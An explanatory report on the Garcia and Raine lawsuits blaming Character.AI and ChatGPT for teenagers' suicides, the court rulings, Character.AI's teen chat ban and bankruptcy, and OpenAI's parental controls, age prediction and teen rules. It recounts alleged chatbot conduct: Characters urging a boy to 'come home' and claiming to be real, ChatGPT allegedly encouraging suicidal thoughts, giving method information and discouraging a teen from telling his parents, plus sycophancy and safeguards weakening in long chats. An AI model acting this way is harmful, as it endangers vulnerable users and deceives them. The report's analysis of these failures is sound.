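# The teen-harm lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI, and the product changes that followed

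## What did the Setzer and Raine families allege, and what happened in court?

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI* are American lawsuits in which parents blame the maker of an AI chatbot for their teenager's suicide. Megan Garcia filed the first in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, eight months after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Matthew and Maria Raine filed the second in a California state court in August 2025, four months after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Garcia settled in January 2026. A San Francisco court is managing the Raines' case together with a growing number of other claims against OpenAI. Since the lawsuits were filed, Character.AI has stopped allowing users under 18 to have open-ended conversations with its AI characters, and OpenAI has introduced parental controls.

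Character.AI and OpenAI's ChatGPT both run on large language models, systems that learn from large amounts of text to generate replies. Character.AI is a companion chatbot, meaning one that people use for ongoing personal conversation, often with the software playing a friend, partner or fictional character. Its "Characters" include fictional people, celebrities and interviewers. Users can make their own by entering a name, a description and a definition, though the company's model and training data still shape the replies most. ChatGPT is a general assistant for tasks such as schoolwork and writing. It can also store details from earlier conversations and use them later, so a student who starts by asking for help with homework may end up confiding in it.

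### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised Garcia's account of her son's last year. She assumed it was true, as the rules require early in a case. The parties settled before the account could be tested at trial.

Sewell downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. He talked to a Character presented as a licensed therapist, but mostly to Characters modelled on figures from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen. Garcia alleged that some of these conversations became romantic and sexual, and that her son was addicted within a couple of months. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the Daenerys Character. He spent more time alone in his room, left the school basketball team and began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. His parents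 took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. On 23 February 2024 his parents confiscated his phone. Five days later he found it and wrote to the Character about coming home to her, and the replies encouraged him to come. He died by suicide shortly afterwards.

Megan Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that the platform had no way to protect Sewell or alert an adult when he confided suicidal thoughts (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025). She also said she had not been allowed to read his final messages because the company claimed they were trade secrets.

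Garcia's central legal theory was design defect, a product-liability claim that a product's design made it unreasonably dangerous. She alleged that the app didn't check users' ages and gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content. She also blamed the Characters' human mannerisms. Characters stuttered and wrote "uhm", an ellipsis imitated a person typing, and many Characters insisted they were real people when asked. The app was rated for ages 12 and up until August 2024. Garcia also brought claims for negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment, intentional infliction of emotional distress and wrongful death.

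Garcia also sued Google and Character Technologies' two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, alleging that the model behind Character.AI began at Google and that the founders left to get around Google's safety rules. Both men were Google engineers who built LaMDA, an earlier conversational model. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and founded Character Technologies. Google supplied the startup with cloud computing from May 2023, and in August 2024 it licensed the startup's technology in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both men. Google answered that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that investing in a company and selling it services did not amount to aiding wrongdoing. The founders argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them.

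### What Judge Conway decided in May 2025

The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case. A motion to dismiss tests whether the claims could succeed if the plaintiff's allegations were true, so defeating one only allows the case to continue.

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers, so Character.AI's users have a right to receive what the Characters write. Conway held that a company may assert its customers' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer vendor challenge a law on behalf of the young men who could not buy from her. But the output still had to be speech for the users to have a right to receive it. The defendants compared it to video games and social media, which the Constitution protects. Conway found that they had not explained how a model's output resembles either. She focused on whether the output expresses anything,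 and drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a platform that leaves content decisions to an AI tool has made any expressive choice of its own. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage".

Some press accounts overstated this ruling. Courthouse News reported that Conway had said the company's language models are not speech. The Free Speech Center included her qualification, which matters because she left the defendants free to raise the argument again with evidence.

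Conway's ruling on product liability was also partial. Courts do not generally treat ideas, words or images as products, and they disagree about whether software platforms are. She held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia could therefore base a product claim on a missing age check, but not on a Character's remark about death alone.

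Conway, of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the conduct was directed at Sewell and his mother was not present for it. Google stayed in the case both as the alleged maker of a component and as an alleged accomplice. The accomplice claim required actual knowledge of wrongdoing, and Conway thought it plausible that Google had that knowledge, given its employees' own research into the dangers of its models. The founders could renew their objection to jurisdiction after 90 days, once Garcia had gathered evidence on the question. She was still opposing Shazeer's renewed motion in September 2025.

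The order drew sharp criticism. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman called it plainly wrong to doubt that words strung together are speech. He also rejected the line between an app and its contents, arguing that nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does, and that design is part of a developer's expression. That objection is stronger against the complaint about human mannerisms, which consist largely of words, than against the complaints about a missing age check or report button, which one can describe without quoting any replies. On age checks, Goldman answers that the Constitution bars the government from mandating them online. The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, called Conway's First Amendment analysis cursory and noted that the defendants had no automatic right to appeal immediately.

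No higher court took up these questions in Garcia's case. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five families' cases, including hers. Conway's order therefore remains one trial judge's provisional view, which other courts may find persuasive but need not follow. The settlement terms are undisclosed, so outsiders cannot tell how much the companies paid or whether they promised the families anything about the product.

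### Raine v. OpenAI

Tech Justice Law Project, a litigation group that had helped bring Garcia's case, prepared the Raine complaint with the law firm Edelson, basing it largely on what the group had learned about Character.AI. They filed it in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 against three OpenAI companies, chief executive Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors. The claims were strict product liability and negligence, each for defective design and for failure to warn, as well as unfair business practices and wrongful death.

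According to his parents, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in the autumn of 2024 and later confided in it about his state of mind. They allege that over the following months ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his family. He died in April 2025.

The features the Raines blame overlap with Garcia's list. In a petition filed with the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lawyers for other plaintiffs listed the features blamed in both *Raine* and seven later suits: a memory that stored intimate details, mannerisms that conveyed human empathy, a tendency to prolong conversations, availability at every hour, and heightened sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter the user even when that is harmful or false. All eight suits concern GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.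 The Raines allege that OpenAI rushed to release it in May 2024, ahead of a Google announcement, and compressed months of planned safety testing into about a week.

The Raines' most distinctive evidence comes from OpenAI's own moderation software, which scores messages for signs of danger. According to the complaint, it flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The conversations nevertheless continued. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported the family's claim that OpenAI used its technology to block people seeking copyrighted material but chose not to do the same when users talked about self-harm. If that is right, OpenAI could have stopped such a conversation and chose not to, so the dispute is more about design than about the limits of the technology.

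On the day of the filing, OpenAI published a post listing safeguards it hoped to improve, including blocking harmful content and making emergency services easier to reach. In its formal answer in November 2025, the company denied responsibility. It argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown significant risk factors, including suicidal thoughts, well before he used it. OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT, because its terms barred minors from using it without a parent's consent and barred anyone from circumventing its safeguards.

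The misuse argument looks like the weakest of the three. Product law generally expects a manufacturer to plan for foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that a 16-year-old will use a popular homework tool without signed permission. Attempts to talk a chatbot past its safeguards are nearly as common. The 100 referrals are more difficult for the family, because they show that ChatGPT often gave the recommended response. But they are also evidence that OpenAI's system repeatedly registered signs of danger while the conversation stayed open.

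### Why it is hard to prove that a chatbot caused a suicide

To hold a product's maker liable for a death, the family must show that a defect helped cause the death, not only that the defect existed beforehand. This means comparing what happened with what would have happened under a safer design. The comparison is unusually uncertain for suicide, which seldom has a single cause. A distressed teenager may also turn to a chatbot because of the distress, so heavy use can be a symptom, a cause or both.

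Both sides could use Sewell's history. A defendant could point to his diagnosis, to his therapist's view that social media was to blame, and to the confiscation of his phone five days before he died. Garcia could reply that his decline and diagnosis came after he started using Character.AI, and that the therapist didn't know he was using it. OpenAI says Adam's suicidal thoughts began before he used ChatGPT. Earlier risk does not defeat the Raines' claim, because under California law a defect must be a substantial factor in the harm but need not be the only one. The Raines do have to show what ChatGPT added to that risk.

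Courts are also reluctant to hold one party liable for another's suicide. In Florida, a defendant ordinarily has no duty to prevent a suicide unless it has taken custody of the person, as a hospital does. Judge Conway found a duty on different grounds, because the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control it. Her ruling established for the time being that Character.AI owed Sewell a duty of care, but left open whether a lack of care caused his death.

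The judge's distinction between the app and its contents would have made Garcia's case harder to prove at trial. She would have had to trace her son's death to the app's design, but the most disturbing evidence was the text of the chats. For example, Character.AI's own age rating allowed 12-year-olds, so an age check that enforced it would still have let in a 14-year-old. The lack of an age check matters to causation only if the company should also have set a higher minimum age or given younger users a different product.

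Unlike plaintiffs in older suits over books or games, families in these cases have a written record of what the product told the user and when. But that record is better evidence of what a company could have known than of what a different design would have achieved. Neither the 377 flags nor the 100 referrals can show what Adam would have done if ChatGPT had ended the conversation or alerted a parent, so expert witnesses will have to argue that point. The lawyers who petitioned the San Francisco Superior Court expected at least 15 experts across eight cases and said disputes over whether their testimony was admissible were virtually inevitable.

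In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. That case concerned social media and is no precedent for chatbots, but it shows that a jury can be persuaded. Plaintiffs in both kinds of case face much the same problem of separating a product's effect from everything else in a young person's life.

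### The coordinated California cases

On 6 November 2025, Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. Four concerned deaths, including that of 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey. A week later, the two groups asked the courts to manage these cases and *Raine* together, so that a single judge could rule on shared questions and witnesses would not have to testify separately in all eight cases.

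OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it on 3 February 2026, creating Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431 with 12 cases. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13, but Murphy left one out because proper notice had not been given. He stayed all 12 cases until a coordination judge was assigned, and the stay barred new motions over evidence and further challenges to the complaints. The Raines had filed first and OpenAI had already answered their complaint, but they now had to wait for the other cases. Coordination does not require them to share a trial, since California judges can coordinate the preparation of cases and still try them separately.

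The group has grown quickly. At a hearing in July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers expected it to grow from about two dozen suits to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Microsoft was also a defendant by then. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*). Murphy's order set no trial date for *Raine* or any other case, and the litigation could last for years.

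Four more private suits reached the San Francisco court on 14 October 2026, the day eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, reported that Tech Justice Law, as the group now calls itself, expected the private suits to join No. 5431. One of the four concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026).

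### Federal pressure in autumn 2025

On 16 September 2025, three weeks after the Raines sued, Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism. Garcia asked Congress to preserve state product-liability law, forbid "romantic or sensual" chatbot output for children, require safety testing, crisis protocols and age assurance (any method of establishing a user's age), and guarantee that parents could see their own children's data. Raine spoke about Adam. Another parent, in testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), described a surviving son who needed constant monitoring in residential treatment, and credited Garcia with the courage to sue Character.AI.

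That autumn, the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, ordered chatbot companies to hand over information about their products' effects on children. It can issue such orders without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Senators also proposed the GUARD Act, which would bar companies from offering companion chatbots to minors.

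## What did Character.AI change for minors, and what became of the company?

Character.AI first tried to make its chats safer for teenagers, and later stopped offering teenagers open-ended chats, which are conversations with an AI character that have no fixed task or end. Users under 18 could still have these chats for a year after Garcia sued. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end them for minors. It filed for bankruptcy less than a year later, and by early December 2026 a court was about to consider the sale of the app.

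### Protections before the ban

Character.AI's earlier protections for minors included a separate model for under-18s and notifications after 30 to 60 minutes of use, according to SQ Magazine's summary of statistics about the company. A separate model allows stricter replies for teenagers without changing the product for adults. But it protects only users the company knows are under 18, and Garcia alleged that the company did not check users' ages. The notifications tell users how long they have been chatting but let them continue. Neither measure dealt directly with the emotional attachment that Garcia blamed for her son's decline.

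The company also had to police the Characters that its users made. Shortly after Garcia sued, reporters at the technology site Futurism found many Characters devoted to suicide. Some claimed expertise in prevention in their profiles, yet drew users into role-play that romanticised suicide, and one discouraged a reporter from contacting a crisis line. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalled these findings and called the company's approach to safety "deeply reactive". The findings show that Characters about suicide, the subject of the lawsuit, were getting past the company's moderation, but they can't show how often teenagers came across harmful Characters, because the reporters were searching for them.

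The Kentucky Attorney General has also sued the company, alleging that it lacked adequate content filtering and parental controls. Parental controls let a parent link to a teenager's account, restrict features and receive certain alerts.

### The ban on open-ended chat

Six weeks after Garcia testified to the Senate, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November 2025. Until then, they could chat for no more than two hours a day, a limit that would shrink over the four weeks (Fortune, 2025). Users of all ages averaged 80 minutes a day, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*, so the initial limit would have affected only people who used the app much more than most.

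Some of the heaviest users got brief grace periods, according to Particle.news' *Character.AI Finalizes Teen Chat Ban, Launches Guided ‘Stories’ Experience*. In a sworn declaration a year later, the company's chief executive said that eliminating minors' access took several months from October 2025. The announcement had given four weeks, so some teenagers may have kept their chats past the deadline.

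Teenagers could still make videos and streams with Characters and use the app's feed, and the company gave them a new feature called Stories. The user picks two or three Characters, a genre and a premise, and the software generates an illustrated choose-your-own-adventure story. This format leaves less room for a teenager to confide in a Character or build a relationship with it over months. The Kentucky Attorney General discusses Stories while objecting that the company removed only one feature and left other harmful ones in place.

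The ban depends on age assurance, because a teenager whom the company mistakes for an adult can still use the adult product. Character.AI planned to start with age prediction, in which an in-house model estimates from account and behaviour signals whether someone is under 18, and then use outside verification. A model can screen millions of people without asking them for anything, but it will miss some teenagers and misclassify some adults. Verification is harder to fool but requires users to hand over more personal information. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child-safety advocates praised the ban when the company announced it, while others questioned how the age checks would work.

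The number of people the ban affected is uncertain. The company said that under 10% of its roughly 20 million monthly users had declared themselves minors. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports a later count by state attorneys general with a similar share for the United States, where 2.1 million of more than 21 million accounts had a declared age under 18. But both figures rely on users to report their own ages, and teenagers who want the adult product have a reason to lie. The Decoder reported that most users belonged to Generation Z or were younger, but that group included many people in their twenties, so the report doesn't establish the number of minors either.

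### The company's reasons and the families' response

The company called the ban "the right thing to do", given the questions people had raised about how teenagers should interact with the technology (IBTimes UK's *Character.AI Bans Teen Chats with Chatbots*). It also claimed to have set a precedent and gone further than its competitors. Garcia replied that the company was not motivated by good citizenship.

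The circumstances give her some support. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) reports that the company made its decision amid lawsuits and growing pressure from lawmakers. The company may also have had a commercial reason, since it had hired an investment bank in August 2025 to find a buyer or new funding, and a company with fewer legal risks is easier to sell. This doesn't rule out real concern for teenagers, but the company had known of Garcia's allegations for a year before it acted.

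Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned about the risk of abruptly ending the chats for young people who had become attached to their companions. When Garcia and others settled, Fortune (2026) recalled that the families' lawyers did not object to protecting minors but also feared the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off access.

The phase-out partly addressed this concern. Teenagers had four weeks' notice and a shrinking daily allowance, so they did not lose a Character overnight, and some of the users likely to be most attached received the grace periods. But four weeks is a short time to give up something a person has confided in for a year. A daily limit also treats everyone alike, although Halpern's warning applies most to the minority who depend on a Character emotionally.

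### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it sells assets or reorganises its debts. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned users that it would wind down the platform if it found no suitable buyer. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023.

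The next day the chief executive, Colin Adams, filed a declaration on the company's finances. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue in August 2026 was $5.3 million, about $2.8 million of it from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising. The company was making an operating loss of $8 million to $9 million a month, and computing accounted for 45% of its costs. Every reply from a Character uses computing power, and Adams said that active users spent an average of two hours a day on the app. This heavy use attracted advertisers but also raised the company's computing costs.

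The company had already been cutting these costs. It spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, according to 404 Media's figures from the declaration, which Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relayed. In the first eight months of 2026 it spent $56.1 million, or about $7 million a month. It saved money by renting cheaper processors, cutting staff, and adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download, instead of building its own. Many employees also left because they doubted the company would survive.

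### Did the ban sink the company?

The bankruptcy came within a year of the ban, which turned away many young users, but the company's difficulties started earlier. Its investment banker, Adam Dunayer, told the court that it had suffered financial and operational problems for several years, and it hired its first bank two months before it announced the ban.

Revenue growth also counts against this explanation. Advertising brought in about $0.5 million in July 2025, before the ban, and five times as much in August 2026. Monthly subscription revenue rose from $0.6 million in January 2024 to a peak of $2.8 million in August 2026. The ban didn't cause revenue to collapse, though revenue might have grown faster if teenagers had still been chatting.

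The gap between income and costs was too wide for the ban to explain. In 2026, computing averaged $7 million a month and salaries and benefits about $2.5 million, a total of roughly $9.5 million, while monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. The company was therefore losing more than $4 million a month before legal costs. At August's level of spending, it would have needed about two and a half times its revenue to break even. Bringing back the declared minors, who had been under a tenth of its users, could hardly have closed that gap. Their chats would also have added to the computing bill, and since the average user cost more in computing than they brought in, the ban may have reduced the losses. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reported that the company itself considered the business unsustainable even without its legal problems.

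The best evidence on the other side is the fall in users. Character.AI had 20 million a month in August 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI CEO Envisions Future With ‘AI Friends’*, and Adams put the figure at about 12 million. If under 10% of the 20 million were minors, removing them all would explain less than a quarter of the fall. The ban's effect could be larger if many teenagers had posed as adults and the new age checks caught them. Other changes, such as the adverts introduced in mid-2025 and the cheaper models, could also have driven people away. As Rijo noted, Adams did not say whether he counted the 12 million before or after the ban, so the size of the fall after November 2025 is unknown.

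Litigation and regulation more plausibly hastened the end, because they made it harder to find money to cover the losses. *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the first bank approached about 28 possible buyers and investors and received only one proposal, which was unusable. It also reports that Dunayer told the court they admired the product but considered "the litigation and regulatory overhang" too great. Dunayer had a reason to stress how thoroughly the company had searched, because he was asking the judge to approve a short auction. Still, his explanation is plausible. Other AI companies have survived large losses because investors kept funding them, and Character.AI could not find such investors.

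In its application to the court, the company cited high costs, possible litigation liabilities and dealings with regulators. On this evidence, the harm families alleged contributed to the company's failure, mainly by scaring off anyone who might have rescued it. The decision to stop teenagers from chatting probably contributed little.

### The sale

Disney, one of two buyers that divided up what was left of the company, agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of its intellectual property, and had paid $7.5 million of this before the bankruptcy. Disney also hired most of the workforce. *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026) puts the number of people left to run the platform at 18. That leaves few people for moderation and age checks, whatever the platform's policy on minors.

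Disney did not want the app. The leading bidder for it was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was registered in Delaware on 13 November 2026, one day before Character Technologies selected its $10 million offer as the opening bid. The purchase covered the app, the AI models, the brand and users' account details and chats, according to *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026). The company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the opening bid. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

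On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid worth over $32 million. Of that, $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The bid and Disney's payment together came to about a twentieth of the 2023 valuation.

Dozens of states had objected to the sale of users' data, especially children's. The company responded in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that it would not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to the buyer, Smirks and Pangs. This commitment can only cover minors the company has identified. If a 15-year-old registered as an adult and the age checks missed this, their chats would be transferred along with adult users' data.

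The buyer's promises are vaguer. In the same announcement, the company said Smirks and Pangs is committed to maintaining Character.ai's "high safety and privacy standards", but did not specify whether the new owner would keep open-ended chat closed to minors who join later. It also did not mention, there or in its bankruptcy announcement, the AI Safety Lab it had promised alongside the ban. The new owner should at least be able to keep sorting users by age, since the assets in the original bid included records of age checks.

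The court first set the sale hearing for 3 and 4 December, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It later moved the hearing to 7 and 8 December, so as of 5 December it had approved neither sale. The company expected to complete both around the end of the month.

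## What did OpenAI change for minors?

OpenAI kept ChatGPT available to teenagers but changed how it treats them. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, had started estimating users' ages by that December, and launched a version called ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. Over the same period, it moved ChatGPT to newer models and wrote rules for how they should answer minors.

### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

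On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. The company gave the example of ChatGPT offering a hotline number when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later giving an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

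OpenAI did not explain the cause, but the way language models work suggests one. A model writes each reply based on the conversation so far, and safety training gives it tendencies rather than fixed rules. Early in a chat, little else shapes the reply. After hundreds of messages, the model's own earlier answers also shape it, and the model tends to continue in the same tone. If those answers were intimate and agreeable, the model is less likely to change its manner abruptly. A very long conversation can also exceed the amount of text the model can process, so an early warning sign may be lost.

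ChatGPT can also lose track of warning signs when a user starts a new chat. In 2026 OpenAI described safety summaries, which give the model context about risks that only become clear over time. In the company's tests of suicide and self-harm cases on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses improved by 39%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained mistakes.

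OpenAI also admitted in the August 2025 post that ChatGPT's filters had let through content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less severe than it was. The company said it was adjusting the thresholds. That should catch more harmful replies, but it doesn't address the Raines' complaint that the moderation software flagged hundreds of Adam's messages and the conversations continued.

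### Newer models and routing

Adam's parents sued in August, after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, the model he used, with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default earlier that month. OpenAI said GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. It also conceded that GPT-4o at times "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". But users could still choose other models, so changing the default did not protect everyone.

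ChatGPT already had software that chose between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI promised to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI had found in tests that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate into breaking them. It was routing conversations this way by October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). The method still depends on software detecting the distress, which is hardest when a user only hints at it.

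### OpenAI's own safety figures

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates could change significantly.

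The company also tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Automated graders rated 91% of its replies compliant with OpenAI's policies, up from 77% for the version released in August. In a sample of 630, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the update than from GPT-4o. OpenAI estimated that non-compliant replies about self-harm had fallen by 65% in real use.

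OpenAI picked test cases that were likely to produce bad answers, so a score of 91% doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandles 9% of all such conversations. The gain over the older model is more informative than the score. But OpenAI also wrote the policies and built the graders, which its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes as language models. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about which replies were desirable.

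OpenAI reported over 95% reliability in long conversations, based on a separate set of hard cases. This figure is the closest to Adam's situation, but it comes from staged tests, whereas his conversations went on for months. OpenAI did not separate teenagers from adults in any of the October figures.

### Parental controls and distress alerts

OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued. A parent can invite a teenager aged 13 or over to link accounts, but the controls take effect only if the teenager accepts. Teenagers can also invite a parent. Either can end the link at any time. If the teenager does, ChatGPT notifies the parent, who can no longer manage the settings or receive alerts.

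Linking accounts adds filters for graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. Only the parent can switch these filters off. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) also lists options for parents to set quiet hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off its memory, voice mode or image generation, and keep the teenager's chats out of model training. Many of these protections require the parent to act. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, memory and the use of chats to improve models are on by default in most places, while quiet hours are off.

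Before ChatGPT alerts a parent, software looks for signs that a teenager may be considering self-harm, and a small team of trained reviewers then examines the case. If they find a serious concern, ChatGPT contacts the parent by email, text message or phone notification. The parent gets a brief description of the type of concern and advice on support, but no part of the conversation. OpenAI cautions that the alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss some cases. In July 2026, it extended the alerts to cover teenagers whose accounts it bans for violent activity, according to an update to OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025).

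Withholding the chats protects teenagers' privacy and may keep some of them from moving to a service their parents don't know about. It also leaves worried parents with little information. In August 2025, OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. A month later it was working out when to contact emergency services, for example if a life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent.

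An alert might have told Adam's parents what he was confiding to ChatGPT, but only if he had agreed to link his account. A teenager who is hiding suicidal thoughts has a reason to refuse, and parents who suspect nothing have less reason to ask. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a group that advises families on technology, called the controls "a good starting point" in OpenAI's launch announcement. A year later, he and Radesky wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. They also listed what outsiders still did not know, including how many families had linked accounts, how quickly alerts arrived and how often the system failed to send one.

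As soon as OpenAI announced the controls, the Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the company's response "vague promises and public relations" and said Sam Altman should either declare ChatGPT safe or withdraw it, Quartz reported. He later told Ars Technica that some of the changes were helpful, though late (*Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage, "Treat us like adults"*). In an open letter, dozens of suicide-prevention experts also credited OpenAI with some progress and urged it to go further and faster.

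### Rules for under-18s

In addition to parental controls, which govern settings, OpenAI has principles for how its models should respond to users aged 13 to 17. It added them in December 2025 to its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. Under these principles, the models should put safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals. They should also encourage offline relationships, set clear expectations, and treat teenagers as neither children nor adults.

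The principles call for extra care with self-harm, romantic or sexualised role-play, dangerous activities, eating disorders and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. In an emergency, the model should urge the teenager to contact emergency services or a crisis line. The rule on secrets is relevant to Adam's case because his parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in them. But OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes the principles as intended behaviour. OpenAI has to train its models to follow them, and that training can fail in the same ways as earlier safety training.

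### Age prediction

These rules apply only if OpenAI knows or guesses that a user is under 18. At first, it relied on teenagers to give their real age or link their account to a parent's. OpenAI was in the early stages of rolling out age prediction when it published the under-18 principles in December 2025, and it gave more detail in January 2026. The model uses how long an account has existed, when and how someone uses it, and the age they gave. It may also use the general topics they discuss, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

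When the system can't reliably estimate a user's age, ChatGPT applies the teen protections. Adults can appeal by sending a live selfie or, in some countries, an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company. OpenAI says Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults had ended up in the teen version and that some saw the checks as an invasion of privacy.

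Mistaking minors for adults is the more dangerous error. At one point the system did this about 12% of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. OpenAI told the newspaper that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

Even a low error rate could leave many teenagers without the teen protections. Engadget put the number of teenagers using ChatGPT at around 100 million a week. If the system mistook 12% of them for adults, 12 million would go without the protections. If 0.15% of that group showed explicit signs of suicidal planning, as OpenAI estimated for users of all ages, that would be 18,000 teenagers a week. Cutting the error rate to 1% would still leave 1 million teenagers without the protections, including 1,500 showing those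 signs. The true numbers could be lower, because some teenagers declare their age and the system may have improved since.

ChatGPT can also remove a teenager's existing protections by mistake. When it classifies a user as having turned 18, it ends the teen protections and the link to a parent. The teenager and parent get about a week's notice, but OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* says that only the teenager can correct an error, by verifying their age. A 16-year-old who wants the adult version has no reason to correct it.

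### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI combined these protections in ChatGPT for Teens, a mode within the ordinary app. ChatGPT automatically places users in this mode if they give an age between 13 and 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18. Many of the additions concern schoolwork. If a student seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, the app can suggest Study Mode, which asks guiding questions instead of just giving the answer. Parents with linked accounts can also receive alerts about eating disorders.

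The new rules on relationships are more relevant to the lawsuits. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. Lauren Jonas, the company's head of youth and families, said it should not call itself a friend either (quoted in Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Teenagers also get more frequent reminders to take a break.

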